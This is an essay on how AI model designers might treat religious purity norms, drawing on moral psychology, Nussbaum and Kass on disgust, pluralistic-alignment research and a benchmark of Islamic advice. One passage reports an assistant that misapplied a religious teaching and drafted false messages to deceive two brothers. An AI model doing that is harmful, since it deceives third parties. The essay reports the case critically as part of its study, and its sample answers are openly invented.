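A designer also cannot avoid the issue by claiming to judge only by harm, because people disagree about what harm is. The same 2019 paper notes that the liberal legal tradition generally does not count offence as harm, although some philosophers dispute this. It also suggests that Haidt's students may have tolerated the disgusting acts because they had absorbed the liberal view of offence. If so, their answer that nobody was hurt relied on a contested view of what counts as harm.

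### Is repugnance a guide to what is wrong?

If revulsion can reveal a real wrong, a designer who sets aside purity norms because they involve no victim may be discarding evidence. The American bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) defended this idea in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. He admits that "revulsion is not an argument", but thinks that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. His examples are father-daughter incest, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder. He argues that nobody can fully justify the horror these acts cause, and that we don't consider the horror less valid as a result.

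He concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence of a violation, and that people who dismiss it bear the burden of proof. He also rejects the harm-and-rights criterion. In his account, liberals recognise only two moral limits on cloning, informed consent and the avoidance of bodily harm, and call every other worry "symbolic", by which he thinks they mean unreal.

Nussbaum (2004), in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, argues that disgust is a poor basis for law. She thinks emotions contain judgments, and that we should ask how reliable those judgments are rather than reject emotion in general. The judgment in disgust is that something will contaminate us. She supports this with research by the psychologist Paul Rozin. In one experiment, people sniffed two vials of the same substance. Those who thought it was cheese usually liked the smell, while those who thought it was faeces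 found it repellent. People also refuse to eat cockroaches they know are sterilised. Disgust therefore depends on ideas about what a thing is and where it has been, and can persist when the danger has gone.

Nussbaum then presents Kass with a dilemma. Many people have felt disgust at Jews, at mixed-race couples and at disabled people in public. If he says their disgust was wise, his position is monstrous. If he says it was foolish, he needs a way to tell good disgust from bad, and he hasn't provided one. She adds that most of his examples involve obvious harm to someone who didn't consent, so we don't need disgust to know they are wrong.

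The dilemma is a strong objection to Kass's claim about the burden of proof, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that repugnance is a reason to look harder. Anger also misleads people, yet Nussbaum doesn't conclude that we should ignore it. She also says, not quite fairly, that Kass wants his readers to ban cloning without further argument. He writes that repugnance "need not stand naked before the bar of reason", and goes on to argue that cloning would confuse children's identities, turn procreation into manufacture and give parents too much control.

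Her treatment of incest is weaker too. She claims that sex between adult siblings typically doesn't inspire disgust, and mentions the lovers in Wagner's *Die Walküre*. An opera is weak evidence, and Haidt's interviews suggest otherwise. On average, 73% of participants said it would bother them to see the acts in his disgusting stories, one of which was about a brother and sister kissing.

In Reason's interview *Discussing Disgust*, Nussbaum explains why she treats anger differently from disgust. A parent whose child is murdered can give reasons for being angry, and others may come to share that anger. A man who finds gay men disgusting has no such reasons to offer. Her distinction also helps with a case in which Western critics are the ones accused of disgust. According to Wainryb, Shweder dismissed Western criticism of female genital mutilation as "yuck responses". Wainryb answers that adults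 carry out the procedure by force on girls as young as four or five and that it does lasting damage to their health, which are reasons someone could weigh without feeling any disgust.

Neither Nussbaum nor Kass settles whether it is wrong for the widow to eat fish. Nussbaum's criticism of disgust applies only to purity norms that depend on disgust, and the widow's neighbours may object out of devotion without finding the fish revolting. Kass appeals to the "widespread repugnances of humankind", but most people are not repelled by a widow eating fish.

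Kass also relies on a distinction between nature and custom that many believers would reject. He denies that the family is one of the "mere cultural constructs" that people can change with little loss. His examples of such constructs are driving on the left or right and burying or cremating the dead. But Muslims and Orthodox Jews regard burial as a religious duty, and Kass, one of the best-known defenders of repugnance, puts it in the same class as a traffic rule. The numbered argument above applies to him as it would to a designer who did the same.

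### Defending the criterion openly

A designer could accept the whole argument and reply that a contestable view may still be justified. Opposition to slavery, for example, was once highly contestable. The designer would then admit that harm, justice and rights have a special place in the assistant's advice and explain why they should.

In her reply to the British judge Patrick Devlin, Nussbaum shows how such a defence might go. In 1957, a government committee recommended that Britain stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting adults in private. Devlin objected in a lecture two years later, arguing that a society falls apart without a shared morality and may therefore use the law to protect it, at least when ordinary people feel intense disgust at a vice. Nussbaum agrees that a society needs a shared morality, but thinks it can consist of core liberal values, which include protecting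 people from harm and leaving them free in matters of deep personal importance. She calls the protection of this freedom "itself a moral norm".

That is much more candid than claiming to have no position, and it gives believers a position to dispute. They can ask why sexual freedom is a matter of deep personal importance while the holiness of a shrine is not, and the designer should answer them.

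Nussbaum hopes that religious people can accept her view that it is irrational to reject our animal nature. When an interviewer asked about this in Reason's *Soundbite*, she replied that the major religions tell people to embrace earthly life. Her examples were that Christianity teaches that Christ was fully human and that Judaism has never been hostile to the body. But a religion can value the body and still regulate it closely. Orthodox Jewish law has detailed rules about food and menstruation, and those who keep them don't usually think they are rejecting the body.

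Liberal perfectionists, who hold that a state may promote a particular idea of the good life, would be more candid still. *Motive Matters* describes them as requiring people to be "liberals all the way down", so they have no need to hide their deeper beliefs behind neutral language. A designer who shared their view could say outright that a life of one's own choosing is better than a life of inherited restrictions. The devout would disagree, but the designer's moral position would be clear to them.

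All these defences have a limit that designers could overlook, because an argument that the law should leave the widow alone doesn't show that she does nothing wrong. People often think the state should permit an act they consider wrong, such as adultery. Nussbaum's argument therefore supports a designer who refuses to help the neighbours punish the aunt, but not one whose assistant tells her that the rule is only a convention.

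### Whose custom?

So far, the complaint has come from people who support the norm. *Should Political Liberals Uphold Universal Values?* reports that political liberals also face the opposite complaint, that they are too permissive and lack the moral resources to criticise oppressive practices. Turiel and Wainryb provide evidence for a complaint of this kind, arguing that the people a custom restricts most often don't accept it.

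Much of their evidence comes from the Druze in Israel, whose traditional families give authority to husbands and fathers. Wainryb and Turiel (1994), in *Dominance, Subordination, and Concepts of Personal Entitlements in Cultural Contexts*, report two studies of family conflicts. The first involved 88 adolescent boys and men from Druze and Jewish communities. Wainryb's later account of the research with the Druze also covers the women and girls. It describes two kinds of conflict:

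- A man objects to something that his wife or daughter wants to do. Participants of both sexes thought that she should give way, and they talked about duties and family roles.
- A woman or girl objects to something that her husband or father wants to do. The same participants thought that she shouldn't interfere, and they talked about his freedom to decide.

So participants were familiar with the idea of personal freedom but reserved it for the men. The women and girls also said that a husband might divorce, throw out or hurt a wife who refused to comply. Most said that the men's demands were unfair and violated the rights of wives and daughters, but thought it better to obey.

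An outsider watching these families would have seen women following the custom and might have concluded that they believed in it. An assistant that defers to custom could make the same mistake. If it tells the nephew that the question is for the community to decide, it leaves the decision to whoever speaks for the community, who is unlikely to be a widow who eats fish.

More precise cultural categories wouldn't solve the problem. Wainryb and Recchia, in *Moral Lives Across Cultures*, note that when researchers find disagreement within a society, they often divide the society into smaller groups, such as urban and rural or liberal and conservative, and then treat each group as uniform. A designer who replaced "Hindus" with "Brahman families in Bhubaneswar" would still put the aunt and her neighbours in one category.

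Part of cultural psychologists' answer comes from Bhubaneswar itself. Usha Menon and Shweder reported in 1998 that Hindu women in the temple town were often discontented. They felt unappreciated, complained loudly, dragged their feet and withheld advice. But Menon and Shweder denied that this was rebellion. They described the women as upholding a moral order that Western feminists had failed to understand, one that ranked chastity, modesty and self-discipline high and liberty and social equality low. Joan Miller similarly argued in 2001 that dissent often concerns the surface of a practice and leaves deeper commitments alone. According to the essay in Items & Issues, it is also a mistake to equate acting for oneself with resisting one's culture, since a woman who chooses a strict religious life is as much an agent as one who leaves it.

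Wainryb replies that Menon and Shweder never say what would count as real resistance. She points out that women in traditional societies have done much more than complain. They have hidden money, run away from marriages and formed political organisations, sometimes at the risk of their lives. She adds that even a woman who sincerely accepts a rule may do so because nobody ever offered her an alternative, and mentions a journalist's report on slaves in Mauritania who could not imagine a world of free people. Other writers find it patronising to tell contented women that they are victims, and Wainryb admits that the question is not simple.

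Each side can discount testimony against its view. Menon and Shweder can treat a complaint as superficial, and Wainryb can treat contentment as a result of oppression. The best approach would be to ask women in private, one rule at a time, whether they would keep the rule if nobody could punish them for breaking it.

Such interviews would also fill a gap in the evidence, because the Druze studies concern the authority of husbands and fathers, not purity. A woman may resent her father's orders and still think that God forbids her to eat pork. The high value that women in Bhubaneswar placed on chastity suggests that some purity norms have sincere support among the people they restrict, but it doesn't show that widows there support the rule against their eating fish.

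Even if many widows do object, their dissent would not support calling the rule a convention. The Druze women said that the men's demands were unfair and violated rights, which is a moral objection. They didn't say that the demands were fine in their village but might be wrong elsewhere. A widow who thinks the rule about fish is unjust and a neighbour who thinks it is sacred both deny that local agreement settles the matter, so an assistant that tells them it does will contradict both.

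### Treating purity norms as universal would be a stance too

If a designer tried to avoid the charge of parochialism by having the assistant treat purity norms as moral rules for everyone, the assistant would contradict people who reject the norms and also many who follow them. Most of the Indian children whom Srinivasan and colleagues interviewed thought it was all right for a Muslim to eat beef, so an assistant that condemned a Muslim for doing so would be stricter than most of those children.

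The norms also conflict. Hindus traditionally cremate their dead, while Muslims bury theirs and regard cremation as forbidden. An assistant could not treat both practices as duties for everyone, so its designer would have to choose between them or find a reason to exempt each group from the other's rule.

Some purity norms also harm people. An assistant that enforced every purity norm would have to tell users to avoid physical contact with people from lower castes. A designer who left out such norms because they are degrading would be making a moral judgment, and surely a correct one, that equal treatment matters more than purity.

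A designer who universalised only the purity norms that nearly every tradition shares, such as the ban on sex between siblings, would still be using agreement to decide which rules bind everyone. Many believers would reject that test, because they think a sacred rule would bind them even if everyone else had abandoned it.

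## How should an AI assistant answer when a purity norm is at stake?

A designer who can't avoid taking a moral position still has to choose one. When a user asks about a purity norm, an assistant could follow any of these policies:

- One harm-and-rights standard everywhere. The assistant judges every act by harm, justice and rights, whoever is asking.
- Purity norms as morality for everyone. Defilement and desecration are also wrong, even for people outside the religion concerned.
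- Defaults set by country. The assistant goes by what most people in the user's country think.
- Defaults set by the user. The assistant goes by the commitments that the user has stated, and may ask about them.
- Attributed disagreement. The assistant explains who holds which view and why, without choosing between them.

Researchers who have written about this mostly combine several of these policies.

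### Particular dharma

Kush Varshney, who works at IBM on alignment (training AI models to behave according to chosen values), draws on Hindu ethics to argue against a single standard. In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), he accuses AI companies of moral absolutism because they decide what counts as "harmless" and the communities that use their models can't change it. He compares this to colonial rulers replacing local moralities with their own. *Culture in the Code* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with Western ones.

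Varshney's alternative relies on a distinction between two kinds of dharma, or right conduct. Sādhāraṇa-dharma is common to everyone and includes telling the truth and not harming living beings. Viśeṣa-dharma is particular and depends on a person's station, skills, family and relationships. A soldier can believe in not harming others and still kill enemy soldiers in battle. Some particular duties have nothing to do with the common ones.

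A particular duty is like a norm that binds only members of a group. If avoiding fish is a Hindu widow's particular dharma, an assistant can take the rule seriously without telling a Christian widow to follow it.

However, critics of the widow's rule object to duties based on station, and people have also used such duties to defend caste. Varshney reports the objection that Hindu moral philosophy is too closely tied to caste and patriarchy to be a good guide, and quotes a reply that both can now be separated from Hinduism. That may be true, but someone has to decide which duties to drop, probably by asking which ones harm people or violate their rights.

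In Varshney's proposal, a community would express its values, perhaps in stories or paintings rather than commandments. Engineers would use this material to train a LoRA matrix, a small set of adjustments to a model's weights, and put it in a public library. When a user asked something, a program called an orchestrator would examine the context and pick which adjustments to apply. When he wrote, researchers had not yet demonstrated such an orchestrator with large language models.

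If the orchestrator applies adjustments based on the stories of orthodox Brahmans, the aunt who eats fish will get their verdict, whether or not she shares their views. Varshney considers the objection that too little absolutism could leave an AI system with no idea of right and wrong, and replies that decolonising AI means dismantling such "paternalistic arguments". A designer still wouldn't know from this reply what the assistant should say to a widow who thinks her community's rule is unjust.

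### Local norms and a common floor

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, also want communities to shape the assistants they use. In *Societal and technological progress*, they reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare society to a patchwork quilt in which courts, customs and habits of compromise hold different communities together. They therefore argue that an assistant should behave appropriately for its setting. To do so, it needs information about that setting, norms that the community can customise, and continual feedback. They would divide authority over its behaviour among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

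In an earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) listed the user's region among the facts an assistant could take into account. In one of their examples, a developer builds a comedy-writing assistant for a religiously conservative country and gives it a different sense of what is appropriate. This is close to a country default, though they would also consider the type of app, the user's social role and the dates of local holidays.

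Leibo and colleagues give a reason to doubt designers who are confident that harm rules are universal and purity rules local. People grow up with both kinds of rule, and others punish them for breaking either, so it is hard to tell from inside a culture which rules are essential and which are "silly". But designers can use comparisons like Shweder's, rather than introspection, to see which judgments people in different countries share. In a footnote, Leibo and colleagues dismiss Turiel's model as "effectively rebutted" by cross-cultural data. That goes too far, because the part of his theory about harmful acts has held up fairly well.

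Leibo and colleagues explain all norms, including purity norms and those against cruelty, by patterns of approval and disapproval among strangers. In their view, someone who calls a norm moral is claiming that it is very important and applies widely. A devout user may still object that his rule about the shrine comes from God and not from his neighbours' approval, and it will be little comfort to him that the theory explains the rule against murder in the same way.

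Leibo and colleagues would let communities customise an assistant only within "broader societal constraints", and the company that provides the underlying model would remain responsible for basic safeguards. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that researchers should put non-negotiable minimum standards first, and accepts that this will rule out a great many preferences that people actually have. It also acknowledges that leading pluralist proposals already include constraints, so the two sides differ mainly over how much priority to give them.

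This proposal comes closest to a single standard for everyone, but it sets only a minimum. An assistant could refuse everywhere to help a family lock up a disobedient daughter and still leave open whether Hindu widows should avoid fish.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers on pluralistic alignment try to build models that reflect people's different values instead of averaging them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three ways for a model to do this:

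- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable. If *W(x)* is the set of reasonable answers to a question *x*, then the model's output *M(x)* should equal *W(x)*.
- A steerable model answers faithfully from whichever perspective someone selects.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

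Overton pluralism is close to the policy of attributing each view to the people who hold it. Steering can implement either a country default or a default set by the user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes fitting models to particular cultures as one popular use of steering.

The designer must also choose whose views to include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between the whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup, and suggests Overton pluralism for a particular group as a topic for research. That approach could suit the widow, who may care how other Hindus argue about the rule but not what Swedes think of it.

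An Overton-pluralistic assistant's answer depends largely on which views its designer counts as "reasonable", and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* admits that defining the window may be difficult. If the designer counts a view as reasonable only when it appeals to harm or rights, the assistant will follow the harm-and-rights criterion. If she includes every view that many people hold, a frightened teenager may read that he deserves to be punished.

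Training a model to give several defensible perspectives seems feasible. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for doing this with a single small model. According to *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), an assistant should also mark the limits of any view it expresses and point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones. It should change its position in response to reasons, not because the user has pushed harder.

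### What a country default gets wrong

Imagine a country with 1,000 users, of whom 700 believe that sex before marriage is wrong and 300 don't. An assistant misjudges a user if it answers as though they hold this norm when they don't, or the reverse.

| How the assistant decides | Users misjudged |
|---|---|
| It assumes that everyone shares the majority view | 300 |
| It assumes that everyone shares the majority view of their social class | 250 |
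| It picks a view at random, in the population's proportions | 420 |
| It asks. A typical 200 users don't answer and get the country default | 60 |
| It asks. Of the 200 who don't answer, 150 reject the norm | 150 |

The country default is wrong about 30% of users, all of them dissenters. In general, if a share *p* of the population holds a norm, a majority default is wrong about a share equal to the smaller of *p* and *1 − p*.

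Setting separate defaults for groups within a country may not help much. Socioeconomic status mattered more than country among the adults in Haidt's interviews, so a designer might set defaults by class. Suppose that 475 of 500 poorer users hold the norm, compared with 225 of 500 richer users. If the assistant assumes that poorer users hold the norm and richer users don't, it will misjudge 25 poorer users and 225 richer ones. It would also need to guess each user's class, and Leibo and colleagues warn that models can easily learn to discriminate when they use sensitive information about people.

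A designer who used distributional pluralism to give advice would get the random policy. With 700 people in the majority and 300 dissenters, it gives the majority's answer to 70% of the dissenters and the dissenters' answer to 30% of the majority, which makes 210 mistakes of each kind. In general, the error rate is *2p(1 − p)*, where *p* is the majority's share. A model that reproduces the spread of opinion is useful to a researcher simulating a survey, but it serves someone seeking advice worse than assuming the majority view.

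Asking reduces the errors from 300 to 60 if the users who don't answer are typical and the others answer honestly. In the last row, dissenters are more likely to stay silent, perhaps because a parent reads their messages, and half of them still get the wrong default. Some may also claim to hold a norm that they reject.

These numbers also overstate how well the country default works, because the assistant would have to know what most people in the country think, and models predict this only moderately well. The table also counts all mistakes equally. An unnecessary warning about pork gelatine wastes a few seconds of a Christian's time, but giving a gay teenager the majority's opinion of him may do much more harm.

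### What changes when the assistant knows the user's faith

In *JaleesBench*, Kadous and Olsen (2026) tested how much this information changes the advice a Muslim receives. They wrote 140 personal dilemmas based on a classical collection of Islamic teachings. After the assistant's first answer, the user pushed back once, for example by insisting that everyone thinks the act is fine. Two AI models then graded the answers from −1 to +1 against the religious texts for that dilemma. An answer that approves something the texts forbid gets −1, however kind it is.

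The researchers ran every scenario first without mentioning the user's religion, then with a statement that he was a practising Muslim, and finally with both that statement and a one-page guide to good companionship. These are the scores for five of the eight systems after the user had pushed back.

| System | Faith not stated | Faith stated | Faith stated, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, an Islamic assistant | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
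| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.26 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.48 | −0.13 | 0.12 |

For every system except Ansari, knowing the user's faith helped more than the guide did. This is good evidence that models can adapt to stated commitments, but weaker evidence about purity norms, because 98 of the dilemmas were ones anybody might face, such as envy or a colleague who takes credit for one's work.

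When the user hasn't stated a religion, an answer that leaves Islam out may disappoint a Muslim but suit a Christian or an atheist. An assistant that always followed Islamic texts would score well in the first column, and would also give Islamic advice to everyone. Kadous and Olsen don't propose this, since they are measuring what Muslim users receive. But a developer who trained a general-purpose assistant to maximise the first-column scores would move towards applying one religion's norms to all users.

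An assistant could instead ask the user, and *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar. It suggests that an assistant could mention religious resources as one possibility, or ask whether the user wants guidance from that perspective. The researchers put 150 everyday questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty to 27 models, and only about 8% of the answers mentioned religion. They also surveyed 1,125 Americans, who on average thought religion would "maybe" come up in an answer.

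The 8% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the ones with the largest gap between models and people. The survey also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone may expect a friend to mention prayer without wanting a chatbot to do so. But their recommendation doesn't depend on the exact size of the gap, because a short question lets religious users say what they want without imposing it on anyone else.

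### Four cases

The table gives invented answers that follow each policy.

| Policy | A Muslim asks whether he may eat sweets that contain gelatine | A Hindu widow asks whether it is wrong for her to eat fish | A user who states no religion asks whether sex before marriage is wrong | A gay teenager in a devout family asks whether he is sinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harm-and-rights standard | "Yes, it wrongs nobody" | "No, it hurts nobody" | "Not between consenting adults who are honest with each other" | "You are doing nothing wrong" |
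| Purity norms for everyone | "Not if it comes from pigs, and nobody else should either" | "Yes, for any widow" | "Yes" | "Yes, if you act on your feelings" |
| Country default | "Not if it comes from pigs" in Pakistan, "yes" in Britain | Whatever most people in India think | "Yes" in a conservative country, "no" in a liberal one | "Yes" or "no", depending on where he lives |
| User's commitments | "As a Muslim, you should avoid it if it comes from pigs" | "Do you want to know what your tradition requires?" | "Would you like a religious perspective?" | "What do you believe yourself?" |
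| Attributed disagreement | "These scholars forbid it, and these allow it" | "Orthodox Brahmans say it is. Critics call the rule unjust to widows" | "Many religious teachers say it is. Many secular people disagree" | "Many religious authorities say gay sex is a sin. Other believers disagree" |

The Muslim user accepts the rule about pork and wants help to follow it, so going by his commitments works best. The harm-and-rights answer is no use to him, because he didn't ask whether he would be wronging anyone. (A strict harm standard might also object to gelatine on behalf of the animal, which isn't what he had in mind either.)

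Knowing that he is a Muslim may not be enough. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the chatbot WisQu is based on Shia thought while most others are Sunni. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) used 960 questions and answers in English and Arabic to test whether models could follow each of four schools of Islamic law. It also tested whether they abstained when unsure. An assistant should abstain here if it can't tell which animal the gelatine came from.

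Quoting a religious text doesn't guarantee a good answer. In one of Kadous and Olsen's scenarios, a user wants to reconcile two brothers by telling each of them affectionate things that the other never said. Ansari found a genuine Islamic teaching that permits some untruths for the sake of peace, applied it wrongly and wrote the false messages. An assistant can avoid such mistakes by sending users to human experts. In an example from *Values in the Wild* (2025), an assistant presents several perspectives and keeps recommending Islamic scholars, even when the user presses for one interpretation. Referring users to scholars is sensible for a disputed ruling, but tiresome when they ask about sweets labelled "pork gelatine".

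The widow's question is harder because it has two meanings. If she wants to know what orthodox tradition requires of her, the assistant can tell her. But she may be asking whether the tradition is right, and then her commitments won't settle the matter, because she is unsure about them. In that case the assistant should set out the reasons on each side, including any objections it knows of from other Hindu women.

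An answer based on harm and rights may be correct, but it assumes that the widow's dead husband's spirit will not suffer because of what she eats. An assistant that gives this answer should mention the assumption, since she may not share it. Defaulting to the majority view in her country also works badly, even if the assistant describes that view accurately, because India contains many communities with different rules for widows and the majority view may not be the view of anyone she knows.

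In the third case, the user has given the assistant almost no context, so it has little basis for defaulting to one country's norms or applying a purity norm to everyone. A full survey of the world's sexual ethics would be accurate but probably more than the user wanted. A reasonable answer might say that people who judge by consent and honesty usually see nothing wrong with the practice, that many religious traditions forbid it, and that the assistant can say more about either view. If the developer prefers that the assistant answer directly in terms of harm and rights, the assistant should at least make clear that it is judging by those standards.

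The teenager's case sets a purity norm against his welfare and rights, and the policies differ most in how they could affect him. Under a country default, the assistant would give a member of a minority the majority's opinion of him. If it applied purity norms to everyone, it would add its own condemnation to any he already hears at home. Listing each view with who holds it is more honest, but a boy who is afraid of his parents may notice only the view that condemns him.

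The harm-and-rights standard does better, although it can't fully answer his question, because "sin" usually means an offence against God and facts about harm don't settle what God forbids. The assistant can still tell him that being gay hurts nobody and doesn't make him worth less. It should ask whether he is safe at home. If he wants to know about his religion, it should explain truthfully what its religious authorities teach and where other believers disagree, instead of assuring him that his faith has no objection.

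That answer puts the child's welfare ahead of the norm and takes no position on the theology. Some devout parents would say that the assistant is undermining them, and they would be partly right. The designer can't satisfy them by claiming neutrality, and would have to argue that a child's safety matters more than his family's authority over what he hears.

Choosing between assistants doesn't solve this problem. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people can pick AI systems that fit their identity, but a teenager's parents may pick for him. They concede that personalization doesn't solve what they call the hard problem of toleration, because a society finds it much easier to tolerate one odd individual than a subgroup that a larger group considers unacceptable. Leaving norms to the community can make the problem worse if the community rejects him.

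### Rules that bind only members

A Christian waiter can tell a Muslim customer, "You can't have the trifle, there's pork gelatine in it." He is saying what follows from a rule the customer accepts, without adopting the rule himself or calling it a custom.

An assistant can do the same by stating the rule as a conditional, such as "If you keep halal, you should avoid these." Two further questions, versions of Turiel's, test whether the assistant has understood what kind of rule it is.

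- The user says, "My host tells me it's fine. Can I eat it now?" An assistant that treats the rule as a convention might say yes. One that treats it as binding on members will say that the host can't waive it.
- The user says, "My Christian colleague wants one. Is that wrong?" An assistant that applies the rule to everyone will say yes. One that treats it as binding on members will say no.

The method works well only when the user's membership is clear. If the assistant doesn't know the user's religion, it can keep the conditional form, which adds a few words to an answer about gelatine. An answer about sex before marriage, however, would need a separate conditional for every tradition and for the disagreements within each one. If the assistant instead guesses from the user's name, language or location, it makes the same kind of mistake as a country default, and a Christian in Pakistan may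 receive answers meant for Muslims.

A religious community may also treat someone as a member whether or not they consent. Orthodox Judaism counts the child of a Jewish mother as Jewish whatever the child comes to believe, and the widow's neighbours think that the rule about fish binds her because of whom she married. An assistant that goes by the user's own account therefore replaces the community's test of membership with individual choice. This is probably the right policy, because the user has to live with the rule and the assistant has no business enforcing other people's claims on her. But a believer who thinks that nobody can opt out of a sacred duty will notice that the policy favours personal autonomy.

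Doubt is the hardest of these problems. Someone who asks whether a rule applies to him may be asking because he is no longer sure that he belongs. Telling the teenager, "If you accept your church's teaching, then it is a sin," leaves him with the same question. He needs to know what the teaching is, why some members reject it, and that he doesn't have to decide today whether he still belongs to the church.

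An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can misjudge a user's beliefs even after asking about them. If a boy said at fourteen that he was a faithful member of his church, the assistant may still answer him as one at seventeen, even though he is now asking questions because he no longer is.
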